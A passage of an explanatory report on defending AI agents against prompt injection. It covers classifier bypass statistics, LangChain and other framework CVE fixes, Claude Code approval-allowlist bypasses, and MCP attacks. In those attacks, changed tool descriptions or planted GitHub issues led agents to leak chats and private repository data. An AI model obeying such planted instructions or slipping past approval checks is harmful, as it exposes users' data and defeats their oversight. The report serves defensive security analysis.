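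These figures count the scenarios in which an attacker eventually found a text that worked, after many tries, so they don't mean that 95 of every 100 hostile emails get through. The automated attacker could also see the classifiers' confidence scores, which somebody emailing a Copilot user can't. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the tests differed from one defence to the next. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL, a rival research system, so they had some stake in the outcome.

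The contest partly addresses the objection about access, because participants with only limited information and feedback still produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 123 against the classifiers at their strictest setting. On a subset of scenarios attempted by both the automated search and the participants, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Chawin Sitawarin, one of StruQ's developers, was a main contributor to the retest. The retest is good evidence that the published attack success rates were far too low, but it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against a particular product with other controls in place.

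The models in that retest are now old, and newer ones may resist better. The latest findings on products are individual breaks, which don't show how often attacks succeed. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days that July. One of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026 and disclosed flaws in it two months later, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. One researcher earned $90,000 for a web page that imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Another $90,000 went to someone who used unusual formatting to get one-time passcodes past a filter meant to remove them from email, much as EchoLeak got a link past Copilot's filter.

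Meta responded to the imitation attack with a better classifier, which Meta says now catches the original technique and 100 variations of it. As eWEEK notes, Meta gave no false-positive rate, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the result.

### What a 99% filter lets through

Suppose that a filter stops 99% of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it stops 200 in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, which is about 13%:

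1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The probability that at least one of the 200 attempts gets through is therefore about 87%, and it reaches 50% after 69 attempts. To keep the overall probability below 1%, the filter would have to stop about 99.995% of attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. An attacker gains nothing by sending the same email 200 times if the classifier gives the same answer each time. But an attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, and a text that works against one customer of a service will probably work against others.

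This makes Meta's 100 variations less reassuring. Even if they were a random sample of what attackers will try, a filter that caught all 100 could still miss up to about 3% of attempts (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed.

A second filter would help a lot if it failed independently of the first. Two independent filters that each catch 99% of attempts would let through one in 10,000, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would fall to about 2%. But Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors, which tend to miss the same attacks because their developers train them on similar examples. A rule that stops the agent from sending data out fails for different reasons than a classifier does, so it is more reasonable to multiply the failure rates of that pair.

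### The defenders' reply

Microsoft doesn't claim that its filters are complete. Like OWASP, it advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable and to contain it. In its 2025 post, Microsoft compares its approach to how operating systems handle memory errors. Programmers can't find every such error, so the system makes each one harder to exploit. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They call detectors "useful—but limited" and say that they are easy to deploy and that they block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

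Filters also make attacks visible. The attacker who needs 200 attempts triggers about 198 alerts, and Microsoft feeds alerts from Prompt Shields into its security monitoring software, where a company's staff can investigate them. This helps against repeated attempts when the attacker has to practise on the victim, but it helps less with a product that anyone can buy. EchoLeak needed only one email, and an attacker with a Copilot subscription could practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked.

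The rest of the defence therefore has to limit what a successful injection can do. Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and keep Copilot from summarising them, which works however persuasive an email is. But somebody in each company has to apply those labels, whereas the repair of EchoLeak required no action from customers. For some actions, Microsoft relies on the user's consent instead. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft accepts that this makes the product less convenient, and requiring approval would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to answer routine mail while its user is away.

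## LangChain: a fix that changed the defaults

Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own servers, but LangChain's maintainers can only publish a new version and wait for application developers to install it. In December 2025 they released a fix for CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in how the framework saves and reloads data. Few developers would have noticed the small repair to the bug, but the maintainers shipped it with three stricter default settings, each of which could break a working application.

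### How saved text became a trusted object

Serialization turns an object in a running program into text, so the program can store it or send it to another machine. Deserialization rebuilds the object from the text. A chat application might serialize its message history when a user leaves and load it the next day. In LangChain's Python version, dumps() and dumpd() write the data, and load() and loads() read it.

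The saved text mixes LangChain's own objects with ordinary data. LangChain marks its objects with a reserved key, "lc", inside a dictionary (a set of named values) so the loader can tell them apart. According to LangChain's *load* reference page, each marked object also carries the name of its class, which determines what the loader builds. A marked entry can also stand for a secret, such as an API key, whose value the loader then fetches.

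Before the fix, the writing functions didn't check whether ordinary data contained the same key. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces LangChain's advisory, which describes how an attacker could exploit this. A model's response includes free-form fields for extra information, and a prompt injection can influence them. If an attacker got a dictionary with the reserved key into one of these fields, LangChain would save it as ordinary data and later load it as one of its own objects.

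Some of LangChain's older streaming functions, which pass on a response as it is produced, saved and reloaded data internally, so a developer could be exposed without ever calling load(). Developers who did call it had reason to think they were safe, because their application was only reading data it had written itself.

By default, the loader looked up secrets in environment variables, where developers commonly keep passwords and API keys, so an attacker could make it read them. An attacker could also make it build objects with settings they had chosen, and some classes make network calls or access files as soon as they are created. An existing check limited the loader to LangChain's own packages, so an attacker couldn't use arbitrary Python classes. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Cyata, whose researcher reported it, stresses that the flaw was in LangChain's core package,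 not in an optional tool.

### Escaping the key

The narrow repair escapes the "lc" key. When LangChain writes an ordinary dictionary that contains "lc", it now wraps that dictionary in another one with a special name. The loader removes the wrapper and returns the contents as plain data. It treats a dictionary as an object only if LangChain's own serialization method produced it.

Ordinary code keeps the two kinds of data apart, as with a parameterised query, so the fix doesn't depend on the model. A hostile email can still mislead the model, but the model's output should no longer turn into an object by this route.

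Escaping alone would break very little. Programs that read the saved text without calling load() might need new code to remove the wrapper. But escaping protects only data that LangChain writes after the upgrade. A hostile dictionary saved earlier has no wrapper, so the new loader can't distinguish it from a real object. Escaping also doesn't help when an outsider supplies the whole file, such as a prompt published for others to load, because the outsider can mark objects in the normal way.

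The stricter defaults limit the damage in both cases. LangChain credits one researcher with the escaping bug and two others with the findings that led to these defaults.

### Three new defaults and the code they broke

| New default | Code that stops working | What its developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| load() builds only classes from LangChain's core package | Code that reloads the developer's own classes or a partner company's models | Name the classes in `allowed_objects` |
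| load() doesn't read secrets from environment variables | Code that reloads an object and expects load() to fill in its API key | Pass the particular keys in `secrets_map`, or set `secrets_from_env=True` for trusted data |
| load() refuses Jinja2 templates | Code that reloads prompts written in Jinja2 | Rewrite the prompts in a simpler format, or set `init_validator=None` for trusted data |

The allowlist of classes probably caused the most work. The old function LangChain documented had no allowlist, and the new one raises an error for any class not on the list. A developer's own list replaces the default, so if it contains only their own class, it excludes the standard message classes stored inside that object. In the current version, developers can instead use a setting that adds a class to the default list.

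LangChain's migration guide seems to be wrong about which developers have to act. It says saved partner models, such as ChatOpenAI, will load without changes. But according to the same advisory, the default covers only the core package, and the reference page puts partner models under a broader setting, "all". A developer who trusted the guide could upgrade and find that a saved model no longer loads.

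The change to secrets makes saved configurations less convenient to reuse. LangChain saves the name of a key instead of the key itself, so one configuration used to work on every machine that had the right environment variables. But an attacker could name any variable, including ones unrelated to LangChain. Setting `secrets_from_env=True` restores both the convenience and the exposure. Passing in only the keys an object needs takes a little more code but is much safer.

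Templates written in Jinja2 can include loops and conditions as well as blanks to fill in, and LangChain warns that they can run arbitrary Python code. In the guide's example, a developer who still needs Jinja2 templates turns off the check and allows only the prompt template class. This blocks other classes, but the template itself could still run code.

The maintainers could have released the escaping by itself and saved the new defaults for a major version. Both releases changed only the last part of the version number (0.3.80 to 0.3.81, for example), which by convention means existing code will keep working. A team whose saved objects stop loading may well go back to the old version until someone has time to edit the code, losing the escaping too.

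In LangChain's defence, it had labelled load() as a beta feature that might change. Developers can also reverse the secrets and template defaults with one argument each without losing the escaping. The change to secrets belonged in the emergency release because the key theft described in the advisory depended on the old setting. The case for including the allowlist is weaker, particularly because it emerged in May 2026 that LangChain's own older functions did not follow the narrow list.

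### Two release lines and two languages

Many applications were still on version 0.3 when the flaw became public, and moving to version 1 would have meant dealing with unrelated changes. The maintainers therefore patched both lines, in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) links to two separate code changes. CodSpeed, a service that measures performance, shows one against the main branch, in *fix(core): serialization patch*, and the other against the 0.3 branch.

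Having two release lines also made the public records less reliable. OSV's copy of the advisory lists only versions before 0.3.81 as affected, so a scanner that relied on it would not warn a developer on 1.2.4. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) gives 1.2.5 as a fixed version but wrongly lists 1.2.5, 1.2.6 and 1.2.7 as affected. GitLab lists both affected ranges correctly.

LangChain's JavaScript version had the same bug, tracked as CVE-2025-68665. Averlon's *CVE-2025-68665* lists four fixed versions because the patch covers two packages with two release lines each. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68665* reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which describes the same escaping and the same change to secrets. If a secret is missing, the JavaScript loader now raises an error, where before it might have continued with an empty value. The error can stop an application immediately, but the developer can see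 why it stopped.

The rest of the hardening differs between Python and JavaScript. The maintainers added no allowlist setting in JavaScript because the loader there could already build only classes from a list of imports that the developer controls. They did add a nesting limit of 50 levels, since extremely deep data could crash the program. Applications with legitimate data nested more deeply have to raise the limit. A company that uses both languages therefore has to install two upgrades and test two different sets of changes.

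### What an allowlist is like to live with

Developers who use LangGraph, a sister library for building agents, have to maintain such a list. LangGraph saves an agent's progress in checkpoints so that the agent can stop and resume. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025), the maintainers fixed a flaw in November 2025 that let a malicious checkpoint run code. The new version no longer loads custom objects that an application saved in the older JSON format.

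An application developer can't always adapt to this alone. MongoDB's component for storing LangGraph checkpoints in its database gave developers no way to pass an allowlist of classes to LangGraph until MongoDB added one. MongoDB records the change in MongoDB's *[LangGraph] Upgrade API used for serialization to allow input of allowed_json_modules*.

LangGraph's maintainers chose a slower change for a newer storage format. LangChain's *allowed_msgpack_modules* explains that the library still loads unlisted types by default but logs a warning, and that developers can turn on a strict mode to block them. This gives people time to adapt, but in the meantime the library also loads unlisted types from attackers.

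The warning isn't always easy to act on. A developer posting as sog wrote in *How to register type in langgraph* that they had seen a warning that one of their types would be blocked in future. They set an environment variable to register the type, but nothing changed. Someone replied that the source code contained no such variable.

A request in LangChain's forum, *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, describes a more serious problem. Supplying any list switches on strict mode, which makes LangGraph return unlisted types as plain dictionaries. If a company that builds on LangGraph registers a few of its own types, its customers' unlisted types would therefore come back as dictionaries too. Code that expects an object may then fail much later, in a place with no obvious connection to the setting. LangChain's loader instead stops with an error during loading,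 which is more abrupt but easier to diagnose.

### The second tightening

Five months after the first fix, the maintainers disclosed a related flaw, CVE-2026-44843 (OSV, *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724*, 2026). Three older features, including the one that stores chat histories, could still call the loader with the broad "all" setting. The December advisory had listed the same three features as affected by the original bug. The new default did not protect them because LangChain's own code overrode it.

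The escaping also missed some hostile dictionaries, which passed through without a wrapper because they wrongly matched a check meant to recognise LangChain's secret entries. The maintainers fixed this in versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3.

The flaw was harder to exploit than the first and had a lower rating, 8.2. It affected only applications that accepted structured data from outsiders and passed it to one of these features without first reducing it to a simple form such as plain text. But an attacker could use it for prompt injection by planting a message object in a stored chat history and giving it the system or assistant role. If the application later put that history into a prompt, the attacker's text would appear as the developer's instructions or the model's own earlier words. Marking untrusted text would help little, because the framework's record of who wrote it would be wrong.

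This time the maintainers decided to retire the three features instead of making them safe for broad loading. They asked developers to move to newer features and announced that future versions would require every caller to name the classes it expects. The same advisory warns against ever using the loader on data from outsiders.

LangChain earlier described its default, the core allowlist, as safe for simple types such as messages and documents. In a newer reference page, LangChain now calls it unsafe for data from an untrusted source and offers a narrower setting that allows only chat messages. The function's own page carries a similar warning but still lists the core allowlist as the default. On the newer reference page, an example a few lines below the warning labels the default "recommended".

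### From the calculator to flags that warn of danger

LangChain has faced this choice between safety and compatibility since 2023. CVE-2023-29374, a flaw in a calculator component called LLMMathChain, became public that April. The model answered arithmetic questions by writing Python, which the component then ran, so an injected instruction could make it run other code. The maintainers replaced the Python interpreter with numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. The calculator still worked for users because arithmetic doesn't require a full programming language. But the component needed a second fix after researchers found that numexpr could also be made to run code.

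Other components had no such substitute. For example, one that answered questions from a database needed to run SQL. In mid-2023 the maintainers moved it and PALChain to a separate package, langchain-experimental. Developers who wanted either component had to install that package and change their imports. Other developers no longer had the risky code on their machines, but the components remained about as dangerous for those who used them.

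The maintainers later added settings with warnings in their names. One agent that analyses tables by running Python won't start unless the developer sets `allow_dangerous_code=True`. A function that loads a saved search index requires `allow_dangerous_deserialization=True`, because opening the index file can run code.

In 2026 LangChain used the same method for LangSmith, its service for testing applications and sharing prompts. A shared prompt can include model settings, such as the web address that requests go to. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026) explains that a malicious prompt could use these settings to send an application's traffic, possibly with its credentials, to an attacker's server. LangSmith's software no longer loads public prompts from other accounts unless the developer sets `dangerously_pull_public_prompt=True`.

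The argument for these flags is that application developers know things the maintainer can't, such as where a file came from. A search index that a developer built on their own computer is safe to load, but the same kind of file from a stranger isn't. A flag keeps the feature available to developers who need it and stops others from using it by accident. Code reviewers can also search for the word "dangerous" and ask why it is there.

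The objection is that the maintainer has passed the risk to someone who may understand it less well. A developer whose application has just stopped with an error will probably look for the quickest way to restart it, and the flag is usually in the error message. The setting then stays in the code, where the product's users never see it. LangChain tells developers to set LangSmith's flag only after reviewing the prompt's contents, but the flag isn't tied to the version they reviewed. If the prompt's owner later changes the prompt, the application may load the new version with the flag still set.

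A flag seems to protect more people when more of them can leave it off. Most applications never need secrets from environment variables when they load a chat history, so turning that setting off by default protects them without any decision on their part. The table-analysing agent can't be used without `allow_dangerous_code`, so everyone who uses it sets the flag, whether their data comes from their own accounts department or from strangers. For that agent, the flag serves more as an acceptance of risk than as a safeguard, and running its code in a container would protect users more.

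The planned requirement would have developers name the classes they expect, which is easier than judging whether the data is safe. Someone loading a chat history may not know whether the data is dangerous, but they do know that it should contain messages, so the loader can refuse a file that contains anything else. This only works if developers write narrow lists, and a developer in a hurry can still choose "all".

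## Langroid, PraisonAI and Claude Code: fixes that left another way through

LangChain's stricter defaults didn't protect three of its older features, because those features called the loader with a broader setting. Maintainers of other frameworks have also closed the route described in a vulnerability report but left another route to the same harmful action.

Suppose a researcher reports that a framework runs code from a local file without permission. The maintainer can block the exact steps the researcher used, or require the developer's permission everywhere the program runs a local file. Repeating the researcher's steps after the patch shows only that those steps no longer work, and another function may still run the file without permission.

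### A harmless probe and a control

In *Beyond the Patch*, independent researcher Garware (2026) tested fixes at six points in four agent frameworks (PraisonAI, Langroid, Agno and CrewAI). Garware argues that frameworks are prone to incomplete fixes because they tend to have several routes to the same sink. A framework may load tools from both a local file and a template, or have one tool that reads files and another that writes them. The problem also occurs outside agent frameworks. Garware cites a study that catalogued thousands of incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel.

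For each fix, Garware installed a release from before it and one from after it, and ran a probe on both. A probe attempts something the rule forbids without doing damage, such as reading a marker file outside the folder a tool may use, or getting the framework to load a file that only records that it ran.

A failed probe alone doesn't prove that a flaw is fixed, because a faulty installation that made a file tool refuse every request would also block the forbidden read. Garware therefore pairs each probe with a positive control, a permitted action at the same point that should succeed, such as reading a file inside the folder. If the control fails, the verdict is "inconclusive" regardless of the probe's result. If the control succeeds, the verdict is "violation" when the forbidden action happened and "no violation observed" when it didn't. The last verdict doesn't mean that the software is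 safe, because a better probe might have succeeded.

This procedure can hide a real violation if the control fails for an unrelated reason. Garware accepts that risk to avoid counting a broken test as a success. Garware also sabotaged the PraisonAI test, for instance by removing the function under test, and the test gave the expected verdict in all 14 scenarios. A trial on Agno showed why such checks are useful when a marker file left over from an earlier run produced a false violation. The PraisonAI test avoids this error by giving each run its own token.

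The study covers only six cases, which Garware picked by hand and tested on two of their own machines. Garware had also reported one of the flaws, and nobody else has reproduced the results. In five cases the probe only varied the input on the path described in the original report, so those cases show that a fix worked against a few more inputs. Only PraisonAI had a second path that stayed open in a release where the reported one was closed. The study therefore can't show how common such gaps are, but the PraisonAI finding has support beyond Garware's own tests, because the public vulnerability records describe the same gap.

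### PraisonAI: one loader at a time

PraisonAI runs teams of agents, and developers can define extra tools for them in a Python file called tools.py. GitLab's April advisory *CVE-2026-40287* (2026) explains that several parts of the framework automatically loaded this file from the folder the program was running in. Anyone who could put a tools.py file there could run code on the machine. The attack doesn't require misleading a model, so this is an ordinary software flaw rather than a prompt injection. But a maintainer securing a dangerous function that receives model output also has to find every route to it.

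The fix added a setting, `PRAISONAI_ALLOW_LOCAL_TOOLS`, which is off by default. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-44334*, the maintainers put the new check in two files but missed a third, which loads the tools that come with a template. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) lists the series of fixes. The table shows them alongside Garware's tests with the setting off.

| PraisonAI version | What the public records list | What Garware found |
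|---|---|---|
| 4.5.128 | An earlier fix to automatic loading (CVE-2026-40156) | Not tested |
| 4.5.139 | The new setting, in two files (CVE-2026-40287) | Both loaders ran the planted file |
| 4.5.140 | No separate fix | The setting first appears in the package |
| 4.6.31 | No separate fix | The reported loader refused the file, but the template loader ran it |
| 4.6.32 | The same check in the template loader (CVE-2026-44334) | Both loaders refused the file |
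| 4.6.40 | A fix for two more loading functions (CVE-2026-47398) | Not tested |

A maintainer who repeated the original attack on version 4.6.31 would have concluded that the flaw was gone. Garware planted the file and called the loading functions directly, so the results show how the loaders behave but not whether a remote attacker could complete every step.

The second row shows a different kind of error, a mismatch between the advisory and the released package. The April advisory lists 4.5.139 as the fixed version, but Garware inspected the package that developers install and found that the reported loader lacked the setting, which first appears one release later. A developer who followed the advisory was still exposed by the original route, and a scanner that compares version numbers would have reported no problem. The scanner could have flagged 4.5.139 once the record reproduced in OSV's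 *CVE-2026-44334* (2026) was published on 8 May, because its affected range starts at that version. Garware doesn't explain how the mismatch arose.

Version 4.6.32 was also an incomplete fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) calls that release a "chokepoint refactor", which suggests that the maintainers wanted every load to pass through one check. But two functions in another file still ran code without the check until 4.6.40. Garware describes this last gap as unfixed, but both OSV and GitLab list 4.6.40 as the fix. The confusion may come from the original report, which GitLab reproduces with "unfixed" still in its table.

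Other repairs in PraisonAI had similar gaps. Rapid7 describes a report that named four vulnerable functions for handling outside requests. The maintainers added a new path check to only three of them and missed two neighbouring functions with the same fault. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-41497*, a fix to the code that starts external programs was incomplete because it had no allowlist of permitted programs.

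A search of the source code would have found the loaders fairly easily, because the reported one, the template loader and the two functions fixed in 4.6.40 all run the file through the same Python call. The maintainers could also add an automatic test that rejects any new use of that call outside one approved function. Missing path checks are harder to search for, because code can access files in many ways.

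Like LangChain's warning flags, the setting also makes extra work for application developers. An application that keeps its own tools in tools.py cannot load them after the upgrade until its developer turns the setting on. Once the setting is on, each loader will run any file with the right name, whoever wrote it. Garware's positive control relies on this behaviour.

### Langroid: a filter, and a mode without one

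Langroid's TableChatAgent answers questions about a table. The model writes an expression for pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and the framework evaluates it. As with LangChain's calculator, a prompt injection could make the model write an expression that runs other code on the machine.

Langroid's first fix came in May 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-46724 Detail* (2025) records that version 0.53.15 checks expressions by default to stop "the most common attack vectors", and that the maintainers added warnings to the documentation. According to Langroid's *Code Injection Protection with full_eval Flag*, the check parses each expression, permits only allowlisted table operations, limits how many the model may chain together, and blocks every variable except the table. Developers who need more of pandas can set `full_eval=True`, which skips the check.

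In February 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-25481 Detail* reported a way around this filter. Part of the check could fail without stopping the evaluation, and an attacker could combine permitted operations to run other code. The maintainers closed the gap in version 0.59.32. The first patch was meant to protect the default mode and failed to do so. The bypass also shows a limit of allowlists, which are safe only if every combination of the operations they permit is safe.

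A third flaw, CVE-2026-54769, became public in July. Debian's *CVE-2026-54769* describes it as an escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, and OSV's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) rates its severity 10.0, the maximum. But the flaw applies when the developer has set `full_eval=True`, which Langroid's documentation had said was only for input from trusted sources. The documentation had also warned that this setting "removes all protection", which would mean there was no sandbox to escape.

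The public record points instead to the code, which was meant to restrict the evaluator in this mode and failed, so there is some basis for calling it a broken protection. Garware's tests favour a different reading. With `full_eval=True`, the probe succeeded both just before and just after the second fix, in versions 0.59.31 and 0.59.32. Garware doesn't count this as evidence of an incomplete fix, because the first two patches concerned the default mode. The third advisory reclassified the openness of the trusted mode as a vulnerability, and since version 0.65.2 that mode has blocked access to Python's built-in functions. Counting three failed attempts to repair one evaluator therefore mixes one real failure with a change of policy.

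The distinction matters less to developers who had turned on `full_eval` in a public application, since their application was already exposed. The documentation mentions that some tests may need the setting, and it could plausibly be carried over from a test into a live product. The new restriction helps those developers, but it may break legitimate expressions that rely on built-in functions. Some developers may also wrongly conclude that the trusted mode is now suitable for untrusted input, even though blocking built-in functions is a much narrower protection than the default filter.

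The next release, 0.65.3, fixed a flaw in how Langroid determines who is calling a tool. In Garware's test, version 0.65.2 ran a tool call from a message marked as coming from the user, and 0.65.3 refused it. Both versions ran the call when it came from the model. This small provenance check stops an outsider from running a tool by writing the call into a message. It doesn't help when a hostile email causes the model to make the call, because the call then comes from the model.

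### CrewAI: a fix without a version number

CrewAI's FileWriterTool lets an agent save files in a chosen folder, but some filenames let it write outside that folder. The fix works out where the new file would really be saved and refuses to write it unless that is inside the folder. Developers had difficulty finding out which release contained the fix.

The record for this flaw, CVE-2026-37007, links to the code change but doesn't list a fixed release. Garware found third-party databases that gave the affected versions as 1.10.2rc1 and earlier ("rc" means release candidate, a trial version), which implied that every later release was safe. But in Garware's test, the later version 1.11.0 still wrote outside the folder, while version 1.11.1 did not. Garware didn't test every trial version in between, so one of them may already have contained the fix.

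Garware blames the wrong range on databases that filled the gap by inference, but the official description seems partly responsible. OSV's *CVE-2026-37007* (2026) reproduces that description, which already contains the limit "<= 1.10.2rc1". Perhaps whoever wrote it named the newest version they had tested. That version was vulnerable, but a database can easily treat it as the last vulnerable one, especially since the record listed no fixed version. A developer on 1.11.0 could then get a clean report from a scanner.

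Checking the code doesn't always show whether a fix works. Garware considered including a file-path flaw in LlamaIndex but found that the function named in the advisory was identical before and after the supposed fix. The maintainers might have changed other code that calls the function, so Garware left the case out as unresolved. Few application developers would make even this comparison before upgrading.

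CrewAI's maintainers fixed two other flaws more generally, one that let an agent read files it shouldn't and one that let it fetch addresses inside a private network. According to their statement in CERT/CC's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), they wrote one shared check for file paths and another for web addresses, and now apply them in more than 20 tools. Correcting a shared check updates all the tools that use it at once. But each new tool still has to call it, and developers can allow unsafe paths again with a setting.

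### Claude Code: which commands need approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer. It asks the user to approve each command unless it recognises the command as safe, such as one that only reads files. This spares the user many interruptions, but Claude Code has to determine from a command's text what it will do.

Two advisories describe failures of this step. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an "overly broad allowlist" of safe commands let an attacker read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's approval. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), errors in parsing commands let an attacker bypass the read-only check and run code. To exploit either one reliably, an attacker had to get hostile text into the model's prompt. More generally, argument filters on supposedly read-only commands proved incomplete.

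A program that normally reads files may have options that write files or start other programs, so a command's name is a poor guide to what it can do. A blocklist of dangerous options has the same weakness as PALChain's blocklist, because the maintainer has to know every dangerous option of every permitted command, including those added in later versions.

If an allowlist replaces the blocklist, a command runs without approval only when the maintainer has listed that way of using it. For anything else, the user is asked first. An omission from the allowlist therefore only interrupts the user, whereas an omission from the blocklist could have led to the loss of their files. But the allowlist has to cover arguments as well as command names, because one that permits a command with all its options can be as weak as the one in the first advisory.

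The drawback is more approval requests. If an agent runs 200 harmless commands in a day and a new allowlist fails to recognise 15% of them, the user has to answer 30 requests that provide no protection. As Costa and colleagues warned, people tire of such requests, and a user who has approved 29 harmless commands may not read the next request. The maintainer can add more safe options to the list, but each one needs a review.

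### Letting the operating system enforce the limit

Both kinds of list depend on the agent's software interpreting a command the same way as the shell that runs it. An operating-system sandbox removes much of that dependence because it limits which files a process can open and which network connections it can make, and it checks what the process tries to do rather than the text of the command. SQLite's authoriser had a similar advantage over the keyword filter in LlamaIndex.

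A sandbox can also reduce the number of approval requests. If a command can't read private files or connect to the internet, the agent can run it without checking what each of its options does. The agent would ask the user only when it needs to go beyond those limits.

A coding agent's sandbox can't be very strict, because the agent has to change the project's files and often download other people's code. An injected instruction could still make the agent damage the project or add code that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. Data can also leave through a permitted website if outsiders can collect it there, much as it left Copilot through a permitted Microsoft service.

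The sandbox also has to be running. CrewAI's Code Interpreter Tool normally ran the model's code in a Docker container. When Docker wasn't available, the tool switched to a weaker sandbox inside Python, which relied on a blocklist that omitted at least one dangerous module. CrewAI's maintainers replied that their documentation described this fallback, but they accepted that users might not expect it. The application kept working, so its developer had little reason to notice the change. Stopping with an error would have made the tool temporarily unavailable, but it would have prevented the model's code from running in the weaker sandbox.

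CrewAI's maintainers first planned to extend the blocklist and considered an option to stop when Docker was missing. By May 2026 they had removed the tool, including the container version, and were directing developers to external sandbox services. This closes the sink in CrewAI itself, but developers who still want their agents to run code must now choose and configure a service, and safety depends on how well they do so. CERT/CC still says that no complete patch is available, although the maintainers state in the same notice that current releases fix all four flaws.

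### Fixes that install themselves

Anthropic delivered both Claude Code fixes by automatic update. When the December advisory came out, users on the standard update setting already had the second fix, and only those who update manually had to install it. For the earlier flaw, Anthropic also forced old versions to update. Although Claude Code runs on the user's machine, as LangChain does, its users had to do almost as little as Copilot's to get the fixes.

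Framework maintainers can't easily adopt automatic updates like Claude Code's, because application developers write code that depends on the framework's behaviour. If PraisonAI had updated itself automatically, some applications would have lost their tools. Claude Code has fewer programs built on top of it, but an automatic update can still disrupt them. For instance, a script that runs the agent unattended could stop at a new approval request. A company can avoid such disruptions by testing each update first, but it then stays exposed for longer and has to read the advisories itself.

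## The Model Context Protocol: tools that the framework does not control

The maintainers of PraisonAI and CrewAI could at least search their own code for every route to a dangerous function, but an agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can call tools whose code its maintainers have never seen. MCP is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and it began at Anthropic. An MCP client in the agent connects to MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools such as a document search or a chat service. A server may run on the user's computer or on someone else's, and its author often has no connection with the people who built the agent.

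The client requests a list of tools from each server and forwards the model's calls to it. The tool descriptions and results go into the prompt, so the model reads text from the server before and after a call. The descriptions can be in the prompt before the user has asked for anything.

Descriptions from all the connected servers share one prompt, so one server's description can change how the model uses another server's tools. *MCP Security Notification* (2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, named this "shadowing".

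### A tool description that changed after approval

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack on an agent connected to two servers. One was a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and the researchers, playing the attacker, controlled the other. The first time the attacker's server started, it offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day, and the user approved it. The second time, the same tool had a new description containing instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent it to the attacker's number instead, along with the user's chat history.

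The agent never had to call the attacker's tool. The harm came from the trusted server's sending tool, so running the attacker's server in a sandbox would have made no difference. The client, a code editor named Cursor, asked the user to confirm the message, but it showed the recipient only as a phone number, and the user had to scroll right to see the chat history.

### A public issue and a private repository

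In the second incident, the server was legitimate and its tool descriptions were accurate. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a user had connected an agent to GitHub's official MCP server and asked the agent to look at the issues in a public repository. One issue contained planted instructions. The agent followed them by reading the user's private repositories and putting private details, including the user's salary, into a proposed code change that anyone could read.

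heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that this didn't exploit a bug in the server. The server works through the user's account, so the agent could read whatever the user could. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, add that the server doesn't ask for confirmation before each file it reads in a repository that the access token covers. The client in the demonstration, Claude Desktop, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. But according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow".

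### What each party could do alone

| Who | Changed description | GitHub issue |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the trusted server | Very little | Filter strangers' text, or offer a mode that can't write |
| Author of the client | Ask the user again when a description changes | Keep each session to one repository |
| Authors of the protocol | Require clients to ask again | Define a label for strangers' text |
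| User | Install only servers from people they trust | Give the agent access to the public repository only |

The developers of the trusted servers had the least information to base a patch on. The WhatsApp server received an ordinary request to send a message. GitHub's server received requests to read an issue, read private files and propose a change, all of which the user was entitled to do. Neither server has access to the conversation between the user and the agent, so neither can check whether the user wanted those actions. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub "alone cannot resolve" the problem by patching its server.

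The client has access to the conversation and every call, but it may connect to hundreds of servers, and its developers can't be expected to know how each one works. When GitHub's server returns plain text, the client can't determine which sentences came from a stranger. The protocol could define a label for such text, but servers would have to apply it and clients would have to act on it.

The user's options are more reliable but have greater drawbacks. Restricting the agent to the public repository would have prevented the leak from the private ones, but the agent then couldn't have helped with private code. Choosing servers carefully would have kept out the hostile description, but it would not have stopped a second experiment in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*. In that experiment, the researchers got the agent to leak the user's contacts without a hostile server, by sending the user a WhatsApp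 message with planted instructions.

### Pinning, signing and asking again

To pin a tool, the client stores a hash of the description the user approved, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Before using the tool, the client hashes the current description and compares the two. Invariant Labs proposed this in April 2025 and ten days later released MCP-Scan, which its *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes as a scanner for hostile and changed descriptions. A user can run a separate scanner without waiting for the client's author to update the client.

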